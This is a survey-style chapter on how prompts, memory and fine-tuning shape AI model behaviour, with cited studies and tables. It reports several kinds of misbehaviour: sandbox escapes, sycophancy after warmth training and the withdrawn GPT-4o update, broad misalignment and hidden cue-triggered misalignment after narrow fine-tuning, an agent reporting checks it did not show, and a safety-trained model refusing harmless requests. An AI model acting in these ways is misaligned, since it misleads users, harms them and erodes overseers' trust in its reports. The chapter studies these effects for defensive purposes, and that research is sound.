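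Training also doesn't have to enforce a limit alone. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that simple measures at deployment, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A model may have learned to respect boundaries in general without learning where a particular one lies, and a few sentences in the prompt can specify that.

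## When a fine-tuned trait appears where it was not wanted

A developer usually fine-tunes a model for particular situations, but the model uses the same weights for every request, so a trait trained for one purpose can appear in unrelated work. OpenAI documented a clear example in April 2026, after its models began mentioning goblins frequently.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

After users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly familiar in tone, OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common, mainly in metaphors. The increase didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, released a few months later, used the words even more.

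ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one of these, Nerdy, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Nerdy used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt described a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language", but the parts that OpenAI published don't mention goblins.

The goblins came mostly from training. OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning. That reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets audited. Even a small advantage in reward makes an output more common, according to the odds formula in the previous section.

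OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But as training went on, the creature words also became more common in answers written without the prompt, so users who never chose Nerdy could see them too. The rate rose by nearly the same factor in both cases, though it started much lower without the prompt.

Reusing the model's own answers probably made the problem worse. Developers can take answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some of those answers mention goblins, the training makes the model mention them more often, including in the answers used for the next round. A reused answer may also be separated from the Nerdy prompt, in which case the model learns the habit as part of its normal style. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found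 suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the mentions of goblins when they tested the model in the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the developer prompt, which required no retraining.

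According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and prohibited talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless clearly relevant. The habit remained in the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the model to mention goblins again.

OpenAI gives no figures for how well the instruction worked and doesn't describe training a comparison model without the reward. The audit and the parallel rise make its explanation convincing, but they don't separate the effect of the reward from that of reused answers.

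### Training for warmth

Goblins are mostly harmless, but a friendlier tone can have more serious side effects. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer style without changing the content. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers.

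The researchers gave the original and warm versions questions with known answers. On average, the warm versions' error rates were higher by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. The gap widened when the question included a wrong belief or an expression of sadness and narrowed when it expressed deference. Most other personal remarks made little difference.

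| What the user added to the question | Extra errors in warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The rows in which the user holds a wrong belief measure sycophancy, such as agreeing that the capital of France is London. Some of this sycophancy may have come directly from the training data, because the rewriting added "validating language" as well as empathy and informality. GPT-4o, which rewrote the answers, had instructions to keep them accurate, but the researchers compared only 50 of them with the originals. Defining warmth more narrowly might reduce sycophancy.

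Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning alone caused the warm models' errors, though the cold and warm answers may differ in more than warmth.

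The warm models also wrote less, averaging 734 characters per answer compared with 877 for the originals. Adjusting for length reduced the accuracy gap only slightly, from 7.4 points to 7.0. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of general knowledge and school maths, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who tested only ability and refusals could easily have concluded that the new tone was safe.

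### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had made a similar mistake with a deployed model a year earlier. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that aimed to make the default personality more intuitive and effective, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

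A small change in weighting can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the main reward and three points higher on user ratings. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower overall. At 70%, it scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI called its diagnosis of the sycophancy an early assessment. It also found some cases in which stored memories made the sycophancy worse, but no evidence that they did so generally.

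The update did well in tests before release, and users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

As with the goblins, the first remedy was a prompt. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the Sunday night after the release, which it said reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, and the full rollback took about 24 hours. It could do this because it still had a version of GPT-4o without the problem.

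### From insecure code to broad misconduct

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples of one narrow task can make it behave badly in unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect, called emergent misalignment, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, having discovered it the year before. They fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. In conversations unrelated to code, some of the models then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or claimed that humans should be enslaved.

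*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two comparisons that helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it for teaching. The apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter more than the code itself.

Even harmless data can cause the problem. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers expressing unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became misaligned to some extent on unrelated questions, while one trained on popular tastes did not. Training on insecure code had a larger effect, but a developer who wants an eccentric character should still test it for misalignment.

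By 2026 the effect was well established. The benchmark *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, including very small adapters. It compares each fine-tuned model with the original and with a model trained on matched harmless data, because a model may have misbehaved before fine-tuning or may only have become less capable. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

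Researchers still dispute why such narrow data has such broad effects. One explanation is that the model has already learned a misaligned character from its earlier training, and fine-tuning strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which removing a small set of directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the original set to a model that had no such fine-tuning made it misaligned. This is strong evidence that these directions contribute to misalignment in that model, though it doesn't explain why insecure code strengthens them.

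### Predicting how far a trait will spread

If spread were random, a developer would have to test every subject after every training run. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more regular pattern in November. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give either unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject, then measured the same trait on others. For each pair of subjects, the rates roughly followed

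Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ a + b Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the share of answers that show the trait on the training subject, and q is the share that show it on the other subject. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. The intercept a and slope b describe how the trait spreads from one subject to the other. The next table gives examples for two slopes, with an invented intercept of −0.5.

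| Rate on the training subject | Rate elsewhere, b = 0.8 | Rate elsewhere, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 16% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 70% | 51% |
| 99% | 91% | 67% |

Most of the usual training settings moved a model along its line without changing the slope much. For example, a lower learning rate or fewer rounds of training reduced the spread mainly by teaching the trait less well. In Qwen2.5-14B, changing the size of the adapter or the penalty on large weights altered the slope by no more than 0.13. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from varying the training schedule, where no successful run learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

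Training different layers did change the slope for unsafe advice. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues compared training only the first three with training only the last three. For a model trained on bad medical advice and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 with the first three and 0.37 with the last three. Training the last three gave the shallower slope in all ten pairs of subjects tested for unsafe advice. Judging by the table, a shallower slope helps most when the model has learned the trait well, and the researchers claim a benefit only in that case.

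Restricting training to the last layers didn't confine sycophancy to the training subject. Whichever layers the researchers trained, the model was about as sycophantic on other subjects as on that one. A model that learned to flatter users in 80% of its legal answers would flatter them in roughly 80% of its financial answers too. This is consistent with the problems with warmth training and the withdrawn GPT-4o update, although neither was limited to one subject.

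The method still needs some measurements outside the training subject, because each pair of subjects has its own line. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were good for sycophancy (a median R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) but much less accurate for unsafe advice (0.67). OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 on one pair, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A developer could use the line to decide what to test first, but it isn't accurate enough to replace testing.

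### Filtering and diluting the training data

The most direct remedy is to remove examples of the unwanted trait from the training data. OpenAI did this with the creature words, but it hasn't published what the filter kept or how much it reduced the habit in later models. A word filter can also remove useful examples, such as those that are actually about frogs.

A trait can spread through training data even when it isn't visible there. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers deleted any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. A developer who trains one model on another's answers may therefore pass on traits that a filter can't detect.

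Another option is to mix the bad examples with ordinary ones, or to train on ordinary ones afterwards. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that both can make a model look well behaved until a prompt resembles the bad examples. In one test, they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to ordinary questions and to prompts containing a cue from the training.

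| Training data | Cue | No cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | The user is bored on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
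| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | The user is preparing a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The fishing figure comes from one question, while the others are averages over eight. The last row qualifies the original finding that insecure code requested for teaching was harmless. GPT-4o showed only 0.3% misalignment in the same test, so the effect depends on the model.

Training on ordinary chats after fine-tuning left much less misalignment than mixing those chats into the fine-tuning data. The experiments used different amounts of data, so the order may not be the only reason for the difference. Both methods preserved factual accuracy in the models that Dubiński and colleagues checked on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

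Mixing in ordinary examples still helps, because it almost eliminated misalignment in ordinary conversation. But a coding agent gets requests for Python all day, so a model that passes a test of chat questions could behave much worse in that job. Developers should test with prompts that resemble every part of the training data, including the parts that other data was meant to dilute.

### Training under an instruction that accounts for the trait

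In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the bad examples in the training data but adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait, and removes it before using the model. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

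The loss function for imitation training may explain why this works. If the model gives the first word of a Spanish answer a 5% probability, that word adds about 3.0 to the loss, and training strongly shifts the model towards Spanish. If the instruction raises the probability to 90%, the word adds only about 0.1. The model then has little left to learn about Spanish, but the capital letters are still unlikely, so it can still learn those. Tan and colleagues offer a similar explanation but consider it incomplete.

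The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the system prompt during training almost eliminated the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code and two other datasets. The models kept the narrow behaviour they had learned and did not become significantly worse at following general instructions. Keeping the narrow behaviour is useful when a developer wants it, but a drawback in a case like insecure code, which the model still wrote.

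In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on sycophancy. In the training data, the user proposed the right answer to each maths problem and the model praised the user before solving it. Without inoculation, Gemma 2B learned to agree with wrong answers too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training made it less sycophantic, but instructions of this kind usually reduced accuracy slightly on the same type of problem. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

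Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but mostly not the sycophancy. So a developer needs to work out whether the problem is the flattering tone or the false agreement, and describe that problem in the instruction. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculation. Such instructions can be hard to find because models often refuse to misbehave. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), simple instructions often failed to bring out the bad behaviour, and the best of ten alternatives was an instruction to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

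This may help explain why mentions of goblins spread. OpenAI rewarded the Nerdy style under a prompt that asked for playfulness, which resembles inoculation, but the prompt did not ask for goblins in particular. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction about writing code did not reduce misalignment unless it mentioned the errors in the code. The comparison is loose, because Tan and colleagues used imitation training and OpenAI used reinforcement learning.

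An inoculated model can also still show the trait when a prompt triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on facts from Hitler's biography, which made it identify as Hitler in 31% of answers to one style of question. Inoculating it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" prevented this almost completely in most training runs. But when the researchers put that instruction back in the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often made the model identify as Hitler. A second inoculation prompt worked much better, and only very similar wording triggered the persona, so the risk varies a lot with the instruction.

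Training a model on its own answers can reduce the problem. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies under the exact inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time when it had written the training answers itself and 21.6% when another model had written them. With self-written answers, prompts with similar or opposite wording no longer had any effect. The same approach helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models. That training probably resembles the more favourable case, since models in reinforcement learning also learn from their own answers.

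Using an invented word as the instruction doesn't solve the problem either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every prompt that contained the word increased misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the word with an English synonym often did too. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour produced activations closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than the prompts' wording did, so developers with access to a model's activations could use it to choose which system prompts to test first.

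## Experiments that compare the methods directly

Most of the studies so far test one method at a time, each with its own models, tasks and scores, so they can't show which method a developer should choose. A few experiments compare two methods directly, but their rankings differ, mostly because they measured different things on models of different sizes.

### A conversational tone

Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, wanted answers that sound natural when a voice assistant reads them aloud. They measured this with the Flesch reading-ease score:

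F = 206.835 − 1.015 (words / sentences) − 84.6 (syllables / words)

Short sentences made of short words score high, and an answer counted as conversational if it scored at least 60.

The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to write questions and answers from Wikipedia articles and then reword the answers in a conversational tone. They kept only answers that scored 75 or more, which left 10,000 pairs. They set aside 1,000 pairs for testing and trained models on between 100 and 9,000 of the others. Their main model was the very small Llama 3.2 1B, and they also trained two small OpenAI models. For comparison, they gave the untrained models a system prompt that asked for a natural, conversational tone and stated the target score. The table shows the percentage of answers that reached that score.

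| Model | Prompt only | Trained on 100 examples | Trained on 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.4 | 90.8 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.6 | 90.1 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, main settings | 23.1 | 77.5 | 97.4 |

The paper states that 100 examples took most configurations above 90%, but its detailed results show this for only six of 23. With 1,000 examples, 16 passed 90%. Depending on the training settings, versions of Llama 3.2 1B scored from 23.2% to 95.1% after 100 examples.

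Fine-tuning clearly raised the score, but the score is a poor measure of tone. "It failed because the disk was full" scores about 103, although a friendly voice assistant might avoid such a blunt answer. Marquardt and Brule also used the same formula to choose the training answers and to judge the results, so the model was trained on exactly what the test measured. Both work for Restack, which sponsored the research and sells software for deploying custom models.

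They concluded that no content was lost, because the trained models' answers were slightly closer in meaning to the expected ones. But the expected answers had the same conversational style, which may explain some of the similarity, and nobody checked whether the models' answers were factually correct. A developer would want that check, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models were less accurate.

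The prompt also contained no sample answers, so the experiment partly compares a description of a style with a hundred or more examples of it. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) reports a fairer comparison, in which Llama 3.1 8B received the same examples of personalised answers either in its prompt or as training data for a LoRA adapter. With one example, the adapter scored about a point higher on both judged measures (5.97 to 4.87, and 6.16 to 5.21). With 16 examples, it was slightly ahead on one (7.66 to 7.32) and slightly behind on the other (7.16 to 7.29), though the adapter's answers matched the wording of the reference answers more closely. A developer with a dozen good samples could therefore try putting them in the prompt before training an adapter.

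### A whole way of working

*AgentHabit* covers much more of an agent's behaviour. Its 23 axes include when an agent asks questions, how it searches, whether it shows its checks and how it decorates its answers. For each axis, the researchers added one instruction to the system prompt, asking for the behaviour that the model showed least often. Averaged across all the axes, the requested behaviour rose from 3.6% to 23.0% of runs for Gemma 4 31B, and from 3.3% to 21.5% for Gemma 4 12B.

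Few axes were near those averages. The next table gives the percentage of runs with the requested behaviour before and after the instruction.

| Requested behaviour | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss a loosely related topic instead of doing the task | 1.9 → 100.0 | 4.4 → 98.8 |
| Use emoji or ornamental symbols throughout | 16.5 → 98.4 | 3.2 → 96.5 |
| Ask questions both before and after the first answer | 6.3 → 52.7 | 6.1 → 61.6 |
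| Mention a check without showing it | 2.2 → 46.5 | 1.3 → 8.9 |
| Search the web only after the first answer | 4.3 → 37.2 | 4.7 → 28.3 |
| Cite a source for each important claim | 4.1 → 6.6 | 3.2 → 8.5 |
| Use code mainly to test a result | 0.4 → 1.2 | 0.6 → 1.9 |

The median change was only 5.8 points for the larger model and 8.1 for the smaller one. Decoration was easy to change, but citing sources and testing results, two habits that make work more thorough, hardly changed. The larger model also became far more likely to mention a check than to test anything with code. The instruction told it to check silently, so the runs can't show whether it did. A developer who prompts for depth should look at the agent's tool calls, because the agent's account of its work may change much more than the work does.

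A low rate doesn't always mean that the model ignored the instruction. Some behaviours are possible only in certain runs, such as those with a result that code can test or a user who replies after the first answer, but the rate is calculated over all runs. Each axis also had only one wording, and each instruction got one run per task.

The same axes tended to be easy or hard to change in both models, with a correlation of 0.909. The two axes with very large changes probably account for much of that correlation, because the rank correlation was lower, at 0.694. Results from one Gemma model should still be a useful first guess for another.

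The second experiment trained Gemma 4 12B to behave like Claude Opus 5, the model whose behaviour differed from it most. One LoRA adapter learned by imitating 258 of Opus's runs on the 86 tasks. Another used DPO, with Opus's runs as the preferred ones and Gemma's own as the rejected ones. The researchers then compared the models on 17 new tasks, using

S = 1 − (1/23) Σ_a ½ Σ_k |p_a,k − q_a,k|

Here p_a,k is the share of one model's labels on axis a that are of type k, and q_a,k is the other model's share. If one model asks the user a question in 70% of runs and another does so in 20%, their shares differ by 0.5 for asking and by 0.5 for not asking, so the distance on that axis is 0.5. Two models with identical profiles have a similarity of 1.

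Gemma's similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after imitation and 0.607 after DPO. The confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than about 0.04 from either method. The trained models were still very close to the original Gemma, with similarities of 0.908 and 0.932. Some of the remaining difference is probably chance, since each profile came from 51 runs.

### Why training worked in one study and not the other

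Marquardt and Brule chose every training answer for one property and then measured that property. Opus's runs, by contrast, differ from Gemma's in many ways, and the training applied to all the text the agent had written, including its reasoning and tool calls. The similarity score averages 23 axes, so movement towards Opus on some can cancel movement away on others. After DPO, for example, Gemma moved closer to Opus in its use of symbols (the distance fell from 0.144 to 0.046) but further away in how it handled missing information (0.268 to 0.346). The researchers found no statistically significant change on any single axis after correcting for testing so many.

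The training in *AgentHabit* was also very light. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the imitation training made 27 updates at a peak rate of 0.00001. With 100 examples, Marquardt and Brule's Llama model had at most about 20 updates, but at rates from 0.0001 to 0.001. Its share of conversational answers rose by only 1 to 10 points at the lowest rate, but by more than 70 points in some versions at the highest. The best learning rate depends on the model, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but stronger training might well have moved Gemma further.

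The two parts of *AgentHabit* also had different targets: the prompts asked for rare behaviours one at a time, while the training aimed at Opus's whole profile. The study therefore doesn't show that prompting works better than fine-tuning, only that a developer can't rely on brief training on another agent's transcripts to reproduce its habits.

### Prompting ahead of fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, found the opposite ranking to Marquardt and Brule. They tried to make two Gemma 2 models bring 500 different concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary requests. For each concept, a language model wrote a steering prompt, and GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers containing the concept for fine-tuning. A judge then gave each new answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the request (r) and fluency (f). The overall score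 is their harmonic mean:

H = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is also 0, so a model can't score well by talking about the bridge and ignoring the question.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small change to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – |
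| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Best activation steering method | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Prompting matched the best form of fine-tuning on the smaller model and did much better on the larger one. Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since Marquardt and Brule's main model was smaller than both. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, so results from a model with 1 billion parameters probably overstate how much a frontier model would gain from fine-tuning.

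The prompting result has held up in a second study. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) tested its own prompts, averaging 93 tokens, on the 9-billion-parameter model and got a score of 1.079. But the test is weak evidence about tone, because its concepts are mostly narrow topics or kinds of word. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also points out that they aren't organised by subject or by how general they are. And mentioning a bridge is much simpler than being patient with an angry customer.

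Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours that are closer to tone and character. They list fine-tuning among their methods but report results only for prompting and activation steering. They steered Llama 3.1 8B but prompted both that model and a stronger GPT model, so the fair comparison is between the two Llama results. A judge model scored each answer out of 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

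| Kind of behaviour | Llama with a prompt | Llama with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a general disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to speak as a particular person. Steered answers also averaged only 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. These averages may include very strong settings, at which the text became incoherent, so careful tuning might do better. Even so, a developer who can get the same personality from a sentence in the prompt has little reason to risk worse answers.

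A small student experiment compared how prompting and training affect refusals, which are closer to a limit than tone or depth are. One model had a system prompt about safety, and the other had extra safety training. With the best prompts, the prompted model refused toxic requests at a rate within 5% of the trained model's, and it wrongly refused at most about half as many harmless ones. The trained model refused nearly every harmless request designed to look dangerous. But the two models came from different families, and the rates of wrongful refusal varied widely over only three runs, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of training. It still illustrates why a test of a limit should also count the legitimate requests that an agent refuses.

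### Memory and fine-tuning for personal preferences

Memory and fine-tuning are most directly alternatives in personalisation, where a system can either retrieve what a user has written before or train a small adapter on it. *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning…* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) tested both on seven datasets. Compared with no personalisation, retrieval improved results by 14.92% on average, an adapter for each user by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%.

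*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that adapters significantly outperformed prompt-based personalisation, including retrieval. This may be because it tested only the 100 users with the longest histories, and adapters helped more when a user had more data. Its method can also combine an adapter with retrieved material, so the adapters may not account for all of the improvement. For a new user with a handful of messages, retrieval is the better choice.

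*PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) also found that fine-tuning did better, this time at identifying persuasive replies. The test used Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. For each of 133 posts by 41 users, the model had to pick out the persuasive reply from an average of 47.5 others. The scores below average four measures of how highly the model ranked the persuasive reply.

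| Personalisation | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| User's most recent exchanges in the context | 26.9 | 25.5 |
| User's most similar exchanges in the context | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| Summary of the user in the context | 27.1 | 26.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the ranking task | 31.2 | 30.2 |
| DPO | 26.3 | 28.0 |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO | 24.5 | 17.4 |

Retrieval barely helped Llama and made Qwen worse. Fine-tuning helped only with the right training objective, and training with SimPO lowered Qwen's score by more than 10 points. The successful version also trained the model to rank replies, so part of its gain may come from skill at that task rather than knowledge of the user.

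The most relevant comparison for tone is in *InterviewSim* (Li, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), which collected interviews with 1,000 public figures and tested whether models could answer later interview questions as each person had. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B imitating 100 of these people. Personality match compares five traits that a judge model inferred from the real and imitated answers. Contradictions are answers that conflict with known facts about the person.

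| What the model had | Personality match | Contradictions | Correct multiple-choice answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's name | 74.8% | 14.7% | 74.4% |
| 100 of the person's earlier answers in the context | 74.8% | 13.8% | 75.4% |
| An adapter trained for that person | 77.8% | 16.6% | 79.0% |
| One adapter trained on all 1,000 people | 61.4% | 18.2% | 76.3% |

The individual adapters matched people's manner slightly better but contradicted the facts more often. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning captures how someone communicates but not what they know. The multiple-choice results don't fit that conclusion, since the individual adapters did best there too. Picking out a fact from several options may be easier for a model than answering freely without inventing anything. The adapters also had more data, with about 1,375 answers per person compared with the 100 in the context.

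In a separate test with GPT-4.1, Li and colleagues used a retrieval system to add the 100 most relevant earlier answers to the context. This improved the personality match and reduced contradictions with all three judge models. With GPT-4o as the judge, the match rose from 71.0% to 78.4% and contradictions fell from 7.1% to 6.3%. Memory may therefore improve manner without the loss of accuracy that came with the adapters, but the researchers didn't try retrieval and fine-tuning on the same model.

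### All three methods on one limit

Zhao and colleagues' study of user preferences comes closest to testing prompts, memory and fine-tuning on the same requirement, which is to respect a stated preference such as a dislike of jazz. The single-sentence reminder described earlier worked better than asking the model to criticise its own answer or showing it worked examples. Retrieving the relevant part of the conversation worked best for most models. Fine-tuning on the study's own examples also improved results, including in longer conversations. But the models date from 2024, and respecting a taste in music is a much less strict requirement than obeying a ban on deleting files.

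No published study appears to test all three methods on one strict limit in the same agent. Open Character Training compared prompts with fine-tuning under pressure to drop a persona, but a persona is a tendency rather than a strict limit. Chen found that safety norms from a vendor's training survived compaction better than company rules in the context, but did not test whether a company rule would also survive if it were trained into the model.

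A direct test could take one company rule, such as not emailing outsiders, and give it to three copies of the same agent, one through the system prompt, one through a stored memory and one through fine-tuning. A fourth copy would have no rule. All four would do the same long jobs, which would include compaction and requests that encourage breaking the rule. A program would count the sessions with any violation. Since it takes 299 clean sessions to rule out a violation rate above 1%, the four versions would need about 1,200 sessions. Some jobs would also have to require permitted emails, so that an agent couldn't pass by sending none.

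Without such a test, a comparison has to combine these experiments with the evidence on each method alone.

| Method | What it shifts well | How it fails | How fast a developer can change or undo it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Format, visible style, topic and simple personas | Agents miss clear rules, especially those that oppose their habits. The text can lose influence in long sessions or disappear in a summary. | Immediately, by editing or deleting the text | Ahead of fine-tuning in Wu and colleagues' test, behind it in Marquardt and Brule's. Many studies of rule-following, with rates from almost 0% to almost 100%. |
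| Memory | Answers suited to one user, even with little data | Retrieval misses useful entries and adds irrelevant ones. Stored beliefs can cause sycophancy, and preferences can spread to unrelated tasks. | At the next retrieval, though traces may remain in the agent's other notes | Well ahead of fine-tuning in Salemi and Zamani's test, behind it in Zhang and colleagues'. Little evidence on strict limits. |
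| Fine-tuning | A consistent style or character that needs no prompt, and general norms with extensive training | Light training may change little. Stronger training can spread a trait to other subjects or reduce accuracy, and violations remain possible. | Slowly, because a change needs new training and tests. Removing an adapter or restoring saved weights is quick. | Strong results for a single style, almost none for a whole profile in *AgentHabit*. Tests of trained limits cover mostly vendors' own norms. |

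## Checks outside the model

Ordinary software can inspect an agent's tool request and refuse it before the harness carries it out, so the limit doesn't depend on the model following a rule. Constraint pinning puts a lost rule back into the context, but a software check works even if the rule is never in the context.

A permission check allows or blocks an action before it happens. An output validator examines finished text or code, for example by counting words, and can reject it or send it back for revision. With a fixed parameter, the software makes a choice that the model would otherwise make. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness with such controls, writes a permission check as

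D: T × A × Σ × P → {allow, prompt, deny}

Here T is the tool, A the arguments (such as an email's recipient), Σ the current state of the system and P the policy. "Prompt" means that the harness asks the user. The check might allow an email to a colleague, prompt for one to an unfamiliar address and deny one to a blocked address.

If the model outputs requests for forbidden actions at a rate v and the check blocks a share c of them, forbidden actions happen at a rate of v(1 − c). Prompts and training can lower v, but never to zero. If the check blocks every forbidden action, c is 1 and the rate is zero whatever the value of v. The check must also be correct. *ToolGuardian* (2026) states that "determinism is not the same as correctness". If the check lacks a needed exception, it makes the same wrong decision every time that exception should apply.

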